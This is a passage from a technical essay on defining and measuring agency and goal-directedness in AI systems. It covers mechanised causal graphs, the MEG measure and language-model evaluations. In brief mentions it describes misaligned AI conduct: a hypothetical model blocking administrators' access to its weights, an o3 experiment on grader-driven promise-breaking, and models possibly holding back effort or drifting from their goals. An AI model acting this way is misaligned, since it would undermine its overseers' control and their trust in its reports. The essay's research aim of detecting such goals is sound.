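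Once the algorithm has all the edges, it checks that every object-level variable has exactly one mechanism as a parent, then tests whether each mechanism edge is terminal. A second algorithm turns the result into an influence diagram. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal edge is a decision, and a variable whose mechanism sends one is a utility. All others are chance variables. Decisions and utilities joined by terminal edges belong to the same agent. If there are no terminal edges, the algorithm returns an ordinary causal graph with no agents.

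Someone who already has an influence diagram can also use d-separation to work out the mechanism edges without experiments. A variable's mechanism matters to the policy if a new parent attached to that variable could carry information about the agent's downstream utility, even given the decision and everything the agent observes when making it. In the original mouse diagram, both the ice and the cheese meet this condition. If the mouse can smell where the cheese is, it can follow a single policy, "go towards the smell", whether the cheese is usually on the left or on the right. How often the cheese is on each side then no longer matters to its policy, though the ice still does.

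This result assumes that the policy is optimal even in situations that never arise. If the cheese were always on the right, a mouse's bad response to smelling it on the left would hurt its performance only if someone moved the cheese. The framework of Hammond and colleagues can represent both agents that meet this standard and agents that only do well on average. The second kind has an extra mechanism edge.

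### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the true diagram if five assumptions hold:

1. If we link each decision to the utilities it affects, every connected group belongs to one agent and contains at least one decision and one utility.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent responds with a policy that is optimal in every situation it could face.
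3. An agent breaks ties between equally good policies in the same way every time.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents through any deterministic function.

The proof shows why these requirements are necessary. For any path from a decision to a utility, the experimenter first sets the mechanisms along it so that the utility copies the decision, and the agent chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the last step so that the utility is 1 when the decision is 0. The agent now chooses 0, so its policy has responded to the utility's mechanism. When the experimenter cuts off the decision's effects, all policies are equally good, and consistent tie-breaking keeps the agent from switching between them. The edge is therefore terminal.

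The first assumption excludes agents that share a utility and agents whose decisions affect their own utility only through another agent's reaction. Consistent tie-breaking is difficult for neural networks because two training runs from different random starting points can produce different policies that are equally good. Repeating the runs reduces this problem.

Optimal response is much more demanding. With $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.55$, right beats left by only 0.05, and a network that has seen few rounds may well choose the wrong side. The experimenter would then miss a real edge. A system may fail to respond because its objective does not depend on the outcome, or because it has not learned which action is best. The optimal response also depends on the decision theory used. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses these graphs to describe how decision theories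 differ, and notes that agents following different theories face different incentives.

The assumption that the experimenter can set any mechanism is just as demanding. Changing the ice in a simulator takes a line of code, but a chatbot's mechanisms include how its users react to advice, which nobody can replace with an arbitrary function. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the algorithm will find a decision. The graph has to include the utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and this variable has to matter enough to shape the behaviour. Some available intervention has to change the best policy, and the system has to be able to respond. These conditions are more realistic, but they do not prevent false positives. In an online discussion of their paper, one author said its main value was that the experiment could be run in principle, which helps to make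 informal arguments about agents precise.

### Mechanisms that are not independent

Much work on causality in machine learning assumes that causal mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one does not change the others and knowing one provides no information about the others. In the standard example, some countries have more high ground than others, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same everywhere.

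An agent's policy violates this principle. A mouse that has learned in a laboratory where the cheese is usually on the right goes right, while one that has learned where the cheese is usually on the left goes left and does just as well. A researcher who studies the mouse only in the first laboratory, and assumes its policy would be the same in the second, will wrongly predict that it mostly fails there.

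Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for any agent's policy and for any mechanism that matters to that policy. They expect it to fail in sociological data and in data from reinforcement learning agents during training. They keep a weak form of it, for mechanisms other than policies, as their fourth assumption. If those mechanisms do respond to one another, as they can in a recommender trained on a model of its users, an influence diagram may misrepresent the agent's incentives.

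### Systems that have stopped adapting

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same of most reinforcement learning systems. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the policy itself usually stops adapting once training ends and the weights are frozen.

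Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. In the online discussion, the author extends the point to biology: evolution in a different world would have given people different reflexes, so even a spinal reflex inherits some agency from evolution. Roman Leventov, a critic of the paper, replies that most people think of agents as physical objects and would find it strange to include the history of an object's creation. He suggests "consequentialist" as a less loaded word than "agent".

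A different word would not solve the problem for learned objectives. Suppose a robot mouse is trained with cheese on the right, and its network learns to value the right-hand square. The experimenter then moves the cheese to the left and trains a new network from scratch, which learns to value the left-hand square. The network and training process together have responded to the move as a cheese-seeker would, so the algorithm labels the cheese as the utility, even though neither network values cheese. The algorithm has correctly identified the training objective, but not what either network learned to pursue. The frozen network matters most for safety because it is what people deploy.

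#### Adaptation without retraining

A network with frozen weights can still change its behaviour when it reads or observes something. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, and use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They put language models in the last group, partly because a user can teach them things in the prompt. If $f$ is the frozen network, $c$ is what it has read so far and $o$ is its current observation, we can define its policy as

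$$\pi_c(a \mid o) = f(a \mid c, o)$$

Changing $c$ changes the policy $\pi_c$ even though $f$ stays the same. On this view, a frozen language model is an agent if information about the consequences of its actions changes its policy in the right way.

Two robot mice with frozen weights can both smell cheese, but only one can read a notice about the ice. On normal ice, both get the cheese 75% of the time, wherever it is. When the ice starts reversing most moves, the mouse that cannot read keeps heading for the smell and succeeds only 25% of the time. The mouse that can read heads the other way and still succeeds 75% of the time. Only this mouse adapts its policy, so the other fails the test for agency. Failing the test doesn't prove that a frozen network is harmless, though. The mouse that cannot read is still good at getting cheese on normal ice, and a system like it could do harm if it pursued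 the wrong thing.

The modeller also has some freedom in deciding what counts as part of the policy. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal structure can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and their algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. In the online discussion, the author answers that repeated rounds give a natural way to tell the two kinds of variable apart, because a mechanism stays fixed within a round while object-level variables change. Leventov doubts that this works for people and other reflective agents, which can change their policy after a single event.

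For a language model, one reasonable convention is to treat text about how actions lead to outcomes as information about mechanisms, and text about the current situation as an observation. The modeller chooses this convention and should state it. The definition also counts some very simple systems as agents. For example, a thermostat with a sensor that detects a reversed heater and a switch that reverses its rule adapts to that one change. Listing the changes to which a system adapts is more informative than a yes or no. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also measuring how quickly and effectively it adapts.

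#### Telling language models about consequences

Several recent experiments change what a language model reads about the consequences of its actions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) offered models outcomes they seemed to prefer and measured whether the quality of their writing changed, whereas other experiments infer a model's preferences from its choices between outcomes. The four writing tasks were persuasive essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations. No model responded reliably to the offers. The models could have written better, because direct exhortation and role-play both changed the quality of their work.

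Offers of harmful outcomes also changed the models' writing, so the models were not ignoring the stated consequences. The simplest explanation is that their choices between outcomes do not reflect goals that guide their effort. A mechanised graph would have an edge from some outcomes to the model's policy for writing, but not from the ones it had seemed to prefer. The paper concludes that a preference found through choices is not necessarily a safety concern, even if it looks misaligned. That is plausible for effort on writing tasks, but the preference might still affect which action an agent picks when it has a direct choice.

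*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares incentives that are merely stated in a prompt with incentives built into the rules of a task. Stating an incentive had no effect in any of the four tasks where the researchers tried it. They had predicted this for one of the four, an inbox-sorting task. Behaviour did change in a bargaining task and a committee task, where the incentive was built into the rules. On one task, the measured response to the incentive was more than twice as large for DeepSeek V4 Pro as for Claude Opus 4.7. A sentence in a prompt may be a poor mechanism intervention because it need not change the consequences of the model's actions, so a null result with stated incentives is weak evidence that a model has no goals.

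*Instrumental Choices* (2026) never states the incentive. Its agents learn about their situation from policy documents, logs and schedules in a simulated workplace. In one pair of conditions, the agent is always permitted to take a certain action, but the action helps with its task in only one of the two. If the agent takes the action more often when it helps, permission cannot explain the difference. This comparison closely resembles cutting a decision off from its effects, and it is probably the nearest practical version of the test for a terminal edge in a frozen language model.

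The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues falls between retraining and prompting, because they changed the model's weights by training it on documents about the grader rather than by rewarding different behaviour. The large effect on promise-breaking in the late checkpoint is strong evidence of an edge from the grader's preferences, as the model understood them, to the model's policy. The effect does not show whether the edge is terminal, because the model might want the grader's approval as a means to something else.

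### Agents as compressible behaviour

Researchers can also study a frozen policy without asking whether it adapts. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's capabilities from subtasks, then measures how fully the model uses them on a larger task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language model on grid navigation and checks whether its internal activations contain the goal's location and the planned route. Both start from a goal that the researchers gave the model. An older proposal addresses the prior question of whether it makes sense to describe the system as having a goal at all.

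Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A *device* description specifies directly how inputs lead to outputs. An *agent* description specifies a goal and assumes that the system pursues it more or less well. If $M_d$ is the probability that all the device descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and $M_g$ is the same for the agent descriptions, then with equal prior odds

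$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

If simpler descriptions get more weight, the test is whether a goal describes the system's behaviour more briefly than a rule mapping inputs to outputs. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally short. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a clearer case. Without search, it only maps board positions to moves, but describing that mapping in full would take a huge list of numbers, while "choose moves that win at Go" is very short. The network can therefore count as an agent by this definition even when its weights are frozen.

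Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a marker that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions specify a move for each combination of the marker's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The agent descriptions each name one balloon as the goal. The score is the negative log-probability of the marker's path, so lower is better. When the marker ran in circles, the device descriptions scored 18.0 and the agent descriptions 37.5. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the scores were 18.2 and 11.3, which gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The test classified a marker that followed the walls as a device, although an observer might say that it wanted to avoid them.

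The result depends on which descriptions the observer allows. In one example, a marker headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, the agent descriptions scored 92.1 and the device descriptions scored 64.5, where lower is better. When agents could change goals, their score improved to 30.3, which beat the devices. The problem is deeper when the devices include every possible computer program. One such program takes a goal and works out how to achieve it, so a device description never has to be much longer than an agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, but this gives agents an unfair advantage unless their planning is penalised too. They accept that whether a system counts as an agent is relative to the observer.

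Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. First, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, there is nothing to compress, because "goes right" is already as short as "wants cheese". Second, the method considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake a rock that happens to block a pipe for an agent. The rock is a weak example, because "stays where it is" is also a very short description and describing the rock as a device would explain it just as well. The general point still holds. In the red-door maze, "heads for doors" and "heads for red things" are equally short and fit the training record equally well, so compression cannot separate them.

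If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo's frozen network would keep playing for more. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, this is evidence against calling the network an agent. It affects the result of the compression method only if the record includes games played under the new rules. With those games included, "wants to win" becomes a poor description and "wants more territory" a good one. The two approaches are therefore compatible, since an observer can intervene first and then look for the goal that best compresses all the resulting behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, whose measure also scores a goal by how well it predicts behaviour, proposes a similar extension.

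The probability that something is an agent does not measure how well it pursues its goal. One marker in the grid experiment took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. Yet the odds in favour of it being an agent were about 98,000 to 1, far higher than for the marker that went straight to the magenta balloon.

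## Degrees of goal-directedness

Suppose two mice can see where the cheese is, and one walks towards it every time while the other does so four times out of five. Both seem to want cheese, but the test in the previous section only determines whether each mouse is an agent, not how goal-directed it is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a numerical measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which builds on Dennett's intentional stance. A policy has a high MEG for a utility function if assuming the system is optimising that function predicts its choices much better than random guessing does.

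### The definition

A utility function does not predict behaviour on its own, because agents differ in skill. If we assumed perfect skill, a single step in the wrong direction would refute the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese. MEG therefore allows for every level of skill. For each attainable expected utility $u$, it uses the most random (highest-entropy) policy that attains $u$. This policy describes an agent with that level of skill and no other systematic tendencies.

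Next, find which of these policies best predicts what the system does. A prediction's score is the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to the system's actual choices. MEG is the best of these scores minus the score of a uniform guess:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi) = \max_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal U,u}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

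Here $\pi$ is the observed policy, the sum runs over its decisions $D$, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before each decision, $|D|$ is the number of options, and the logarithms are natural.

Consider the mouse that walks towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, there is no ice, and the mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. Its expected utility is therefore $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. When there is only one decision, the most random policy for a given expected utility is a *Boltzmann policy*, which chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{expected utility}}$. The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ sets how strongly utility affects the choice. At zero the policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows it settles on the best option. For the mouse,

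$$P(\text{towards}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

With $\beta = \log 2$ this is $2/(2+\tfrac12) = 0.8$, which matches the mouse's behavior exactly, so no policy predicts it better. The average log score is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$. A coin flip scores $\log\tfrac12 = -0.69$, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. For the mouse that never misses, the best $\beta$ is infinite, the log score is 0, and MEG is 0.69.

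These numbers measure how strong the evidence is for the Boltzmann policy over coin flips. If the mouse walks towards the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, that result is about 47 times as likely under the Boltzmann policy as under coin flips, since $e^{20 \times 0.193} \approx 47$.

### What changes the score and what does not

The units of utility are arbitrary, so a good measure should not depend on them. Adding a constant to the utility function or multiplying it by any nonzero number does not change MEG. Researchers often use a simpler method that does depend on the units, which puts the utility function into the Boltzmann formula with $\beta$ fixed at 1. For the mouse that never misses, this method gives a log score of −0.13, which improves to −0.018 when the utilities double. For the 80% mouse, doubling them makes the score −0.82, which is worse than a coin flip. MEG avoids this because the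 best $\beta$ halves when the utilities double, so the predictions stay the same.

The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that walks away from the cheese 80% of the time also has a MEG of 0.19. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that anyone who dislikes this property can give a negative sign to the MEG of policies that do worse than random.

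MEG is never negative. It is zero for a policy that chooses uniformly at random, and its maximum is the sum of $\log|D|$ over all the decisions. A policy reaches that maximum if it is the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. Suppose a mouse always goes through the first of three doors. If the cheese is only behind that door, the mouse's MEG is $\log 3 = 1.10$. If there is cheese behind the first two doors, the best prediction splits evenly between them, and MEG falls to $\log 3 - \log 2 = 0.41$. If there is cheese behind all three, MEG is zero. The mouse behaves the same way in each case, but its choice is weaker evidence that it wants cheese when more of the other doors also lead to cheese. Because the maximum grows with the number of decisions and options, raw scores from tasks of different sizes are not comparable.

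A system also scores zero for any utility function whose value its decisions cannot affect. Every policy then attains the same expected utility, so the most random policy that attains it chooses uniformly and predicts the system's decisions no better than a uniform guess.

When the utility function is known, two policies with the same expected utility always have the same MEG. In the single-decision case, the log-probability that a Boltzmann policy gives to a choice is $\beta$ times the expected utility of that choice, minus a term that depends only on $\beta$ and the situation. Averaged over the observed policy's choices, this log-probability is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal U]$ minus a term that does not depend on the observed policy. Equal expected utility also implies equal MEG over many steps in a Markov decision process, and among policies that do better than random, higher expected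 utility always means higher MEG.

### When nobody knows the utility function

We might suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. We can then calculate MEG for every utility function in a class and take the highest value. One natural class is all utility functions over a chosen set of *target variables*. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* writes the highest value for this class as $\mathrm{MEG}_T(D)$, for targets $T$ and decisions $D$. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three preferences to try: it wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or is indifferent. For a system that follows instructions, the targets have to include the instruction. Otherwise, a system that fetches whatever people ask for would seem to have no consistent goal.

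The *pseudo-terminal goals* theorem relates a target to the steps on the way to it. If the variables $S$ d-separate the decisions from the target $T$, then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D)$$

The proof builds a utility function over $S$ that gives each value $s$ the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it: $\mathcal U^S(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\,\mathcal U^T(t)$. Every policy has the same expected utility under $\mathcal U^S$ as under $\mathcal U^T$, so any prediction that can be made from a goal about $T$ can also be made from a goal about $S$. An observer therefore does not need to examine distant outcomes to detect goal-directedness. If a system's choices affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's.

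The theorem also implies that MEG cannot always distinguish an agent's goal from a variable through which the agent pursues it. The mouse on ice could not see the cheese, and its decision affected its chance of cheese only through its position, so its MEG must be at least as high for position as for cheese, even if it cares only about cheese. If the mouse that can see the cheese always walks to it, however, that mouse ends up on each side half the time, so its MEG is zero for position alone and 0.69 for cheese. In this case, position does not d-separate the decision from the outcome, because the location of the cheese affects both.

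### Calculating it over many steps

In a Markov decision process, a good choice now depends on later choices, which may be imperfect too. *Soft value iteration* handles this by working backwards from the last step. It gives each action a value $Q$, which adds the present utility to a smoothed average of the values available later:

$$Q_{t}(d, s) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{d'} e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(d', S_{t+1})} \;\middle|\; d, s\right]$$

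At the last step, $Q$ is the expected utility. With a large positive $\beta$, the smoothed average approaches the value of the best later action. The most random policy for a given expected utility again chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, so only $\beta$ remains to be found.

The algorithm finds the best $\beta$ by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing $\beta$ in the direction that improves the prediction. The gradient is the expected utility of the observed policy minus that of the predicted one. For the 80% mouse, the algorithm starts at $\beta = 0$, where the predicted policy is random and has an expected utility of 0. The observed policy has an expected utility of 0.6, so a full step moves $\beta$ to 0.6. The predicted policy now attains 0.54, so the next step adds about 0.06. The steps continue towards $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, where the two expected utilities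 are equal. The score is a concave function of $\beta$, so it has no false peaks. For a perfect policy, $\beta$ grows without bound, but the score still converges.

When the utility function is unknown, a neural network can represent the candidate function, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters along with $\beta$. This search can get stuck on a utility function that is good but not the best, so the result is only a lower bound.

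### The cliff experiments

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent an extra square up. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. The researchers calculated MEG for this known reward, then for an unknown utility over squares, which they represented with a small neural network.

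In one experiment, they took a policy and replaced a fraction of its actions with random ones:

| Random actions | MEG, known reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the policy becomes random, because no utility function predicts random behaviour better than a uniform guess. The large gap between them at 10% randomness is more surprising, since nine actions out of ten still aim at the goal. The cliff is probably the reason, because an agent trying to avoid its penalty of 10 would make its mistakes far from the edge, while these policies make them anywhere. Those mistakes lower the expected reward, and MEG depends only on expected reward when the reward function is known. The neural network can learn a utility function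 that penalises mistakes near the edge less, which fits the behaviour better.

In the other experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, and calculated MEG for a policy that was optimal for each size:

| Goal squares | MEG, known reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal grows, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The known-reward score falls for this reason, though it rises slightly between three squares and four. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal, and a utility function that rewards only those nearest squares predicts this behavior better than the actual reward does. With a single goal square, the unknown-utility score is below the known-reward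 score, which is possible because the search gives only a lower bound.

When cheese is behind the first two of the three doors and the mouse always takes the first, the hypothesis that it wants cheese has a MEG of 0.41, while the hypothesis that it wants what is behind the first door has a MEG of 1.10. The mouse may really prefer the first door, or it may just break ties the same way every time. MEG is higher for the narrower goal in both cases, so a researcher who takes the best-scoring utility function to be the learned objective will tend to find objectives that are too specific.

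### Where the measure is weak

A system's MEG depends on which target variables the researcher chooses. A deterministic policy always has the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions, because some utility function gives 1 to exactly those actions and 0 to all others. The same problem arises with the bottle cap's behavioural objective. Calculating a language model's MEG with respect to the text it writes is therefore of little use, since a model that produces the same nonsense every time would score as highly as one that produces a careful plan. The targets need to be effects of the text, such as whether a program runs or a user changes their mind. But if the researcher leaves out the variable that the system's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change depending on whether a variable records the presence of cheese or the amount.

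One could also penalise complicated utility functions instead of excluding actions from the targets. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) does something similar with *sparse* rewards, which are attached to only a few transitions between states. It compares how often a given policy is picked as an optimal policy for a random sparse reward with how often it is picked for an ordinary random reward. A policy that is picked much more often for sparse rewards has a simple goal in this sense. This approach gives less weight to contrived utility functions that fit the behaviour perfectly, but only if the system's real goal is sparse.

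Another limit is that the algorithm for calculating MEG must run different policies in the environment and record the results, although it does not need an explicit causal model. A record of the system's behaviour is not enough, because it doesn't show what other policies would have attained. The calculation may also be intractable for large problems, and the published experiments are all small.

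MEG covers only the situations that come up while the system is being observed, which is its most important limit for learned objectives. Two policies that agree almost everywhere can get very different scores if they differ in their first move, because they then spend their time in different places. In the situations used for training, MEG also does not distinguish a mouse that seeks the cheese from one that seeks a place. On the ice, with the cheese usually on the right, a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 for both goals.

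Suppose the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse knows this, and it still goes right. Its MEG for cheese in this situation is still 0.69, because it does as badly as possible at getting cheese and MEG ignores the sign. Calculating one score for the old and new situations together, with a single $\beta$, separates the goals. A preference for cheese predicts going right in the old situation and left in the new one, so it predicts this mouse's behaviour no better than chance and scores zero. A preference for the right-hand square still scores 0.69. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* leaves such an extension to future work.

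### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It supports this with awkward cases, most about the mouse.

In one example, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, without some qualification, the definition would make any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. MEG avoids this because it gives every policy in the empty grid a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that zero is also the highest score available there, so it does not show that the mouse has no goal. This is correct, but it is a weak objection to a measure of evidence. A hungry mouse may search an empty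 grid, and someone who observes only whether it gets cheese will learn nothing about what it wants. To learn more, the observer could put cheese in the grid or model the mouse's beliefs about where cheese might be.

Another case replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the theorem about influence applies here, because the mouse's choices arguably lead to different states that happen to have the same utility. The theorem is about graphs with no path from the decision to the utility, and this graph may have one, but MEG is still zero by definition because all policies attain the same expected utility. Their worry is justified only when the utility is unknown. In that case, a mouse that always falls in from the left looks strongly goal-directed towards the left-hand route if the target variables include the route, but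 scores zero if they include only the final state. The researchers who defined MEG acknowledge that the result depends on the observer's choice of variables.

Their objection about *granularity* is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and it might not run if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. The general problem is to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition added. MEG can do this only if the two goals lead to different behaviour in the situations tested. If they always lead to the same behaviour, their scores are equal, and if several policies satisfy the broader goal, MEG tends to favour the narrower one. Testing new situations can rule out some candidates, but finer distinctions will always remain untested. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a parallel case outside the grid, in which a language model blocks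 administrators' access to its weights and a developer would want to know exactly what it was trying to prevent.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice in one grid. If the mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on what the other expects the first to do. Game theory has methods for finding the equilibria, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. MEG can avoid some of this difficulty if the second mouse's behaviour is fixed, because we can then treat that mouse as part of the environment and score the first as usual. The loop that Rajcic and Søgaard draw between the two decisions is also avoidable. If the mice move at the same moment, neither can see the other's move first, and the loop is between their policies. But if the second mouse adapts to the first one's policy, the utility that the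 first could attain depends on how the second would respond. MEG's definition assumes one decision-maker in a fixed environment, so the objection still holds in this case.

They argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem either, because different internal states can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given a network's raw weights could not identify which task it had learned. This is weak evidence against methods that study a network's activations during a task.

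Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure shows how well an observer's model fits a system, rather than an objective property of the system. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations of many agents, by looking at features such as persistence without assuming any inner goal. They acknowledge that these simulations may become unrealistic as the ways people use AI agents change.

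*The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts much of this but sees it as less of a problem. It argues that a measure like MEG makes the interpretation explicit, because the researcher has to name the candidate objectives. A high score then shows that maximising *some* objective describes the behaviour well, but not that the agent has any particular objective. That seems right. Once someone has fixed the variables, the candidate utilities and the environment, MEG can be calculated, and two researchers who disagree about the score can find out why. But the score alone gives them no reason to prefer one set of variables to another.

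### Separating willingness from capability

A low MEG may mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* objects that approaches of this kind often equate goal-directedness with performance, which is what the link between MEG and expected utility would lead one to expect. It defines goal-directedness instead as a model's propensity to use the capabilities it has towards a given goal:

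$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

$R$ is the total reward on a task, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the reward the model would get if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means the model fully used its capabilities, even if the result is mediocre, and a score of 0 means it did no better than random. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the model can do.

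In the simplest task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Block heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the best pair 17 cm. Suppose the model could average 16.8 cm by measuring as well as it can, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is $(16.2 - 15)/(16.8 - 15) = 1.2/1.8 = 0.67$. The calculation does not use the 17 cm that a perfect builder would average.

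To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$, the researchers gave each model the subtask on its own. They asked it to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. Then they simulated 10,000 towers. Each simulation added errors of the recorded size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that looked tallest. They did the same for three other tasks:

- In *Cognitive Effort*, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible. The subtasks are listing possible arrangements, working out their heights and choosing the best.
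- *Plan and Execute* adds the work of building the towers. One action in five goes wrong at random, and one update in five contains an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- The *Combined* task also hides the heights, so the model has to measure the blocks first.

The team tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Gemini (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three of GPT (3.5 Turbo, 4 Turbo and 4o) and two of Claude (3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet). Each model attempted every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies, so they were hard to test systematically.

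Most of the models did not make full use of their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They fell short on the two tasks that required measuring, but by so little that the shortfall may be noise. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so.

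Goal-directedness scores also differed from raw ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers when that was all they had to do, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan, so their goal-directedness was lower. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, and mostly matched two other measures of persistence: how readily a model rebuilt a fallen tower, and how many measurements it took when it was free to stop. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring skill would have allowed.

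Longer conversations can make language models less accurate, so the researchers tested whether length, rather than a lack of effort, could explain the results. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length was not the main cause.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small subtask than on a large one. If a model also holds back on the subtasks, its capability estimate will be too low and its goal-directedness score too high. A low score may also reflect a competing goal. For example, developers often train models to keep their answers short, which gives such a model a reason not to measure a block ten times. The score measures how far the model pursues the goal in the prompt and doesn't identify any other goal it might have.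 The best of these older models were already close to full marks, so the same tasks could not show whether later models are more goal-directed.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking capability into account could deal with cases like the black hole, but the formula does not support this. MEG does better when nothing the mouse does affects the outcome, because actual, full and random performance are then all equal and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

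### Later measurements

Both measures average over a whole run, so they can hide a change of goal partway through. An agent that works on its task for the first half of a run and on something else for the second would get a middling score, even though it pursued each goal fully. Arike, Donoway and colleagues study this change directly in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, as an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned objective over time.

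*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which could see the whole grid it had to cross. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves the difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference.

Objects that only looked like goals did affect the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A utility function that gave some value to the key would predict these moves better than the goal in the prompt, but a learned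 habit of moving towards keys would explain them equally well.

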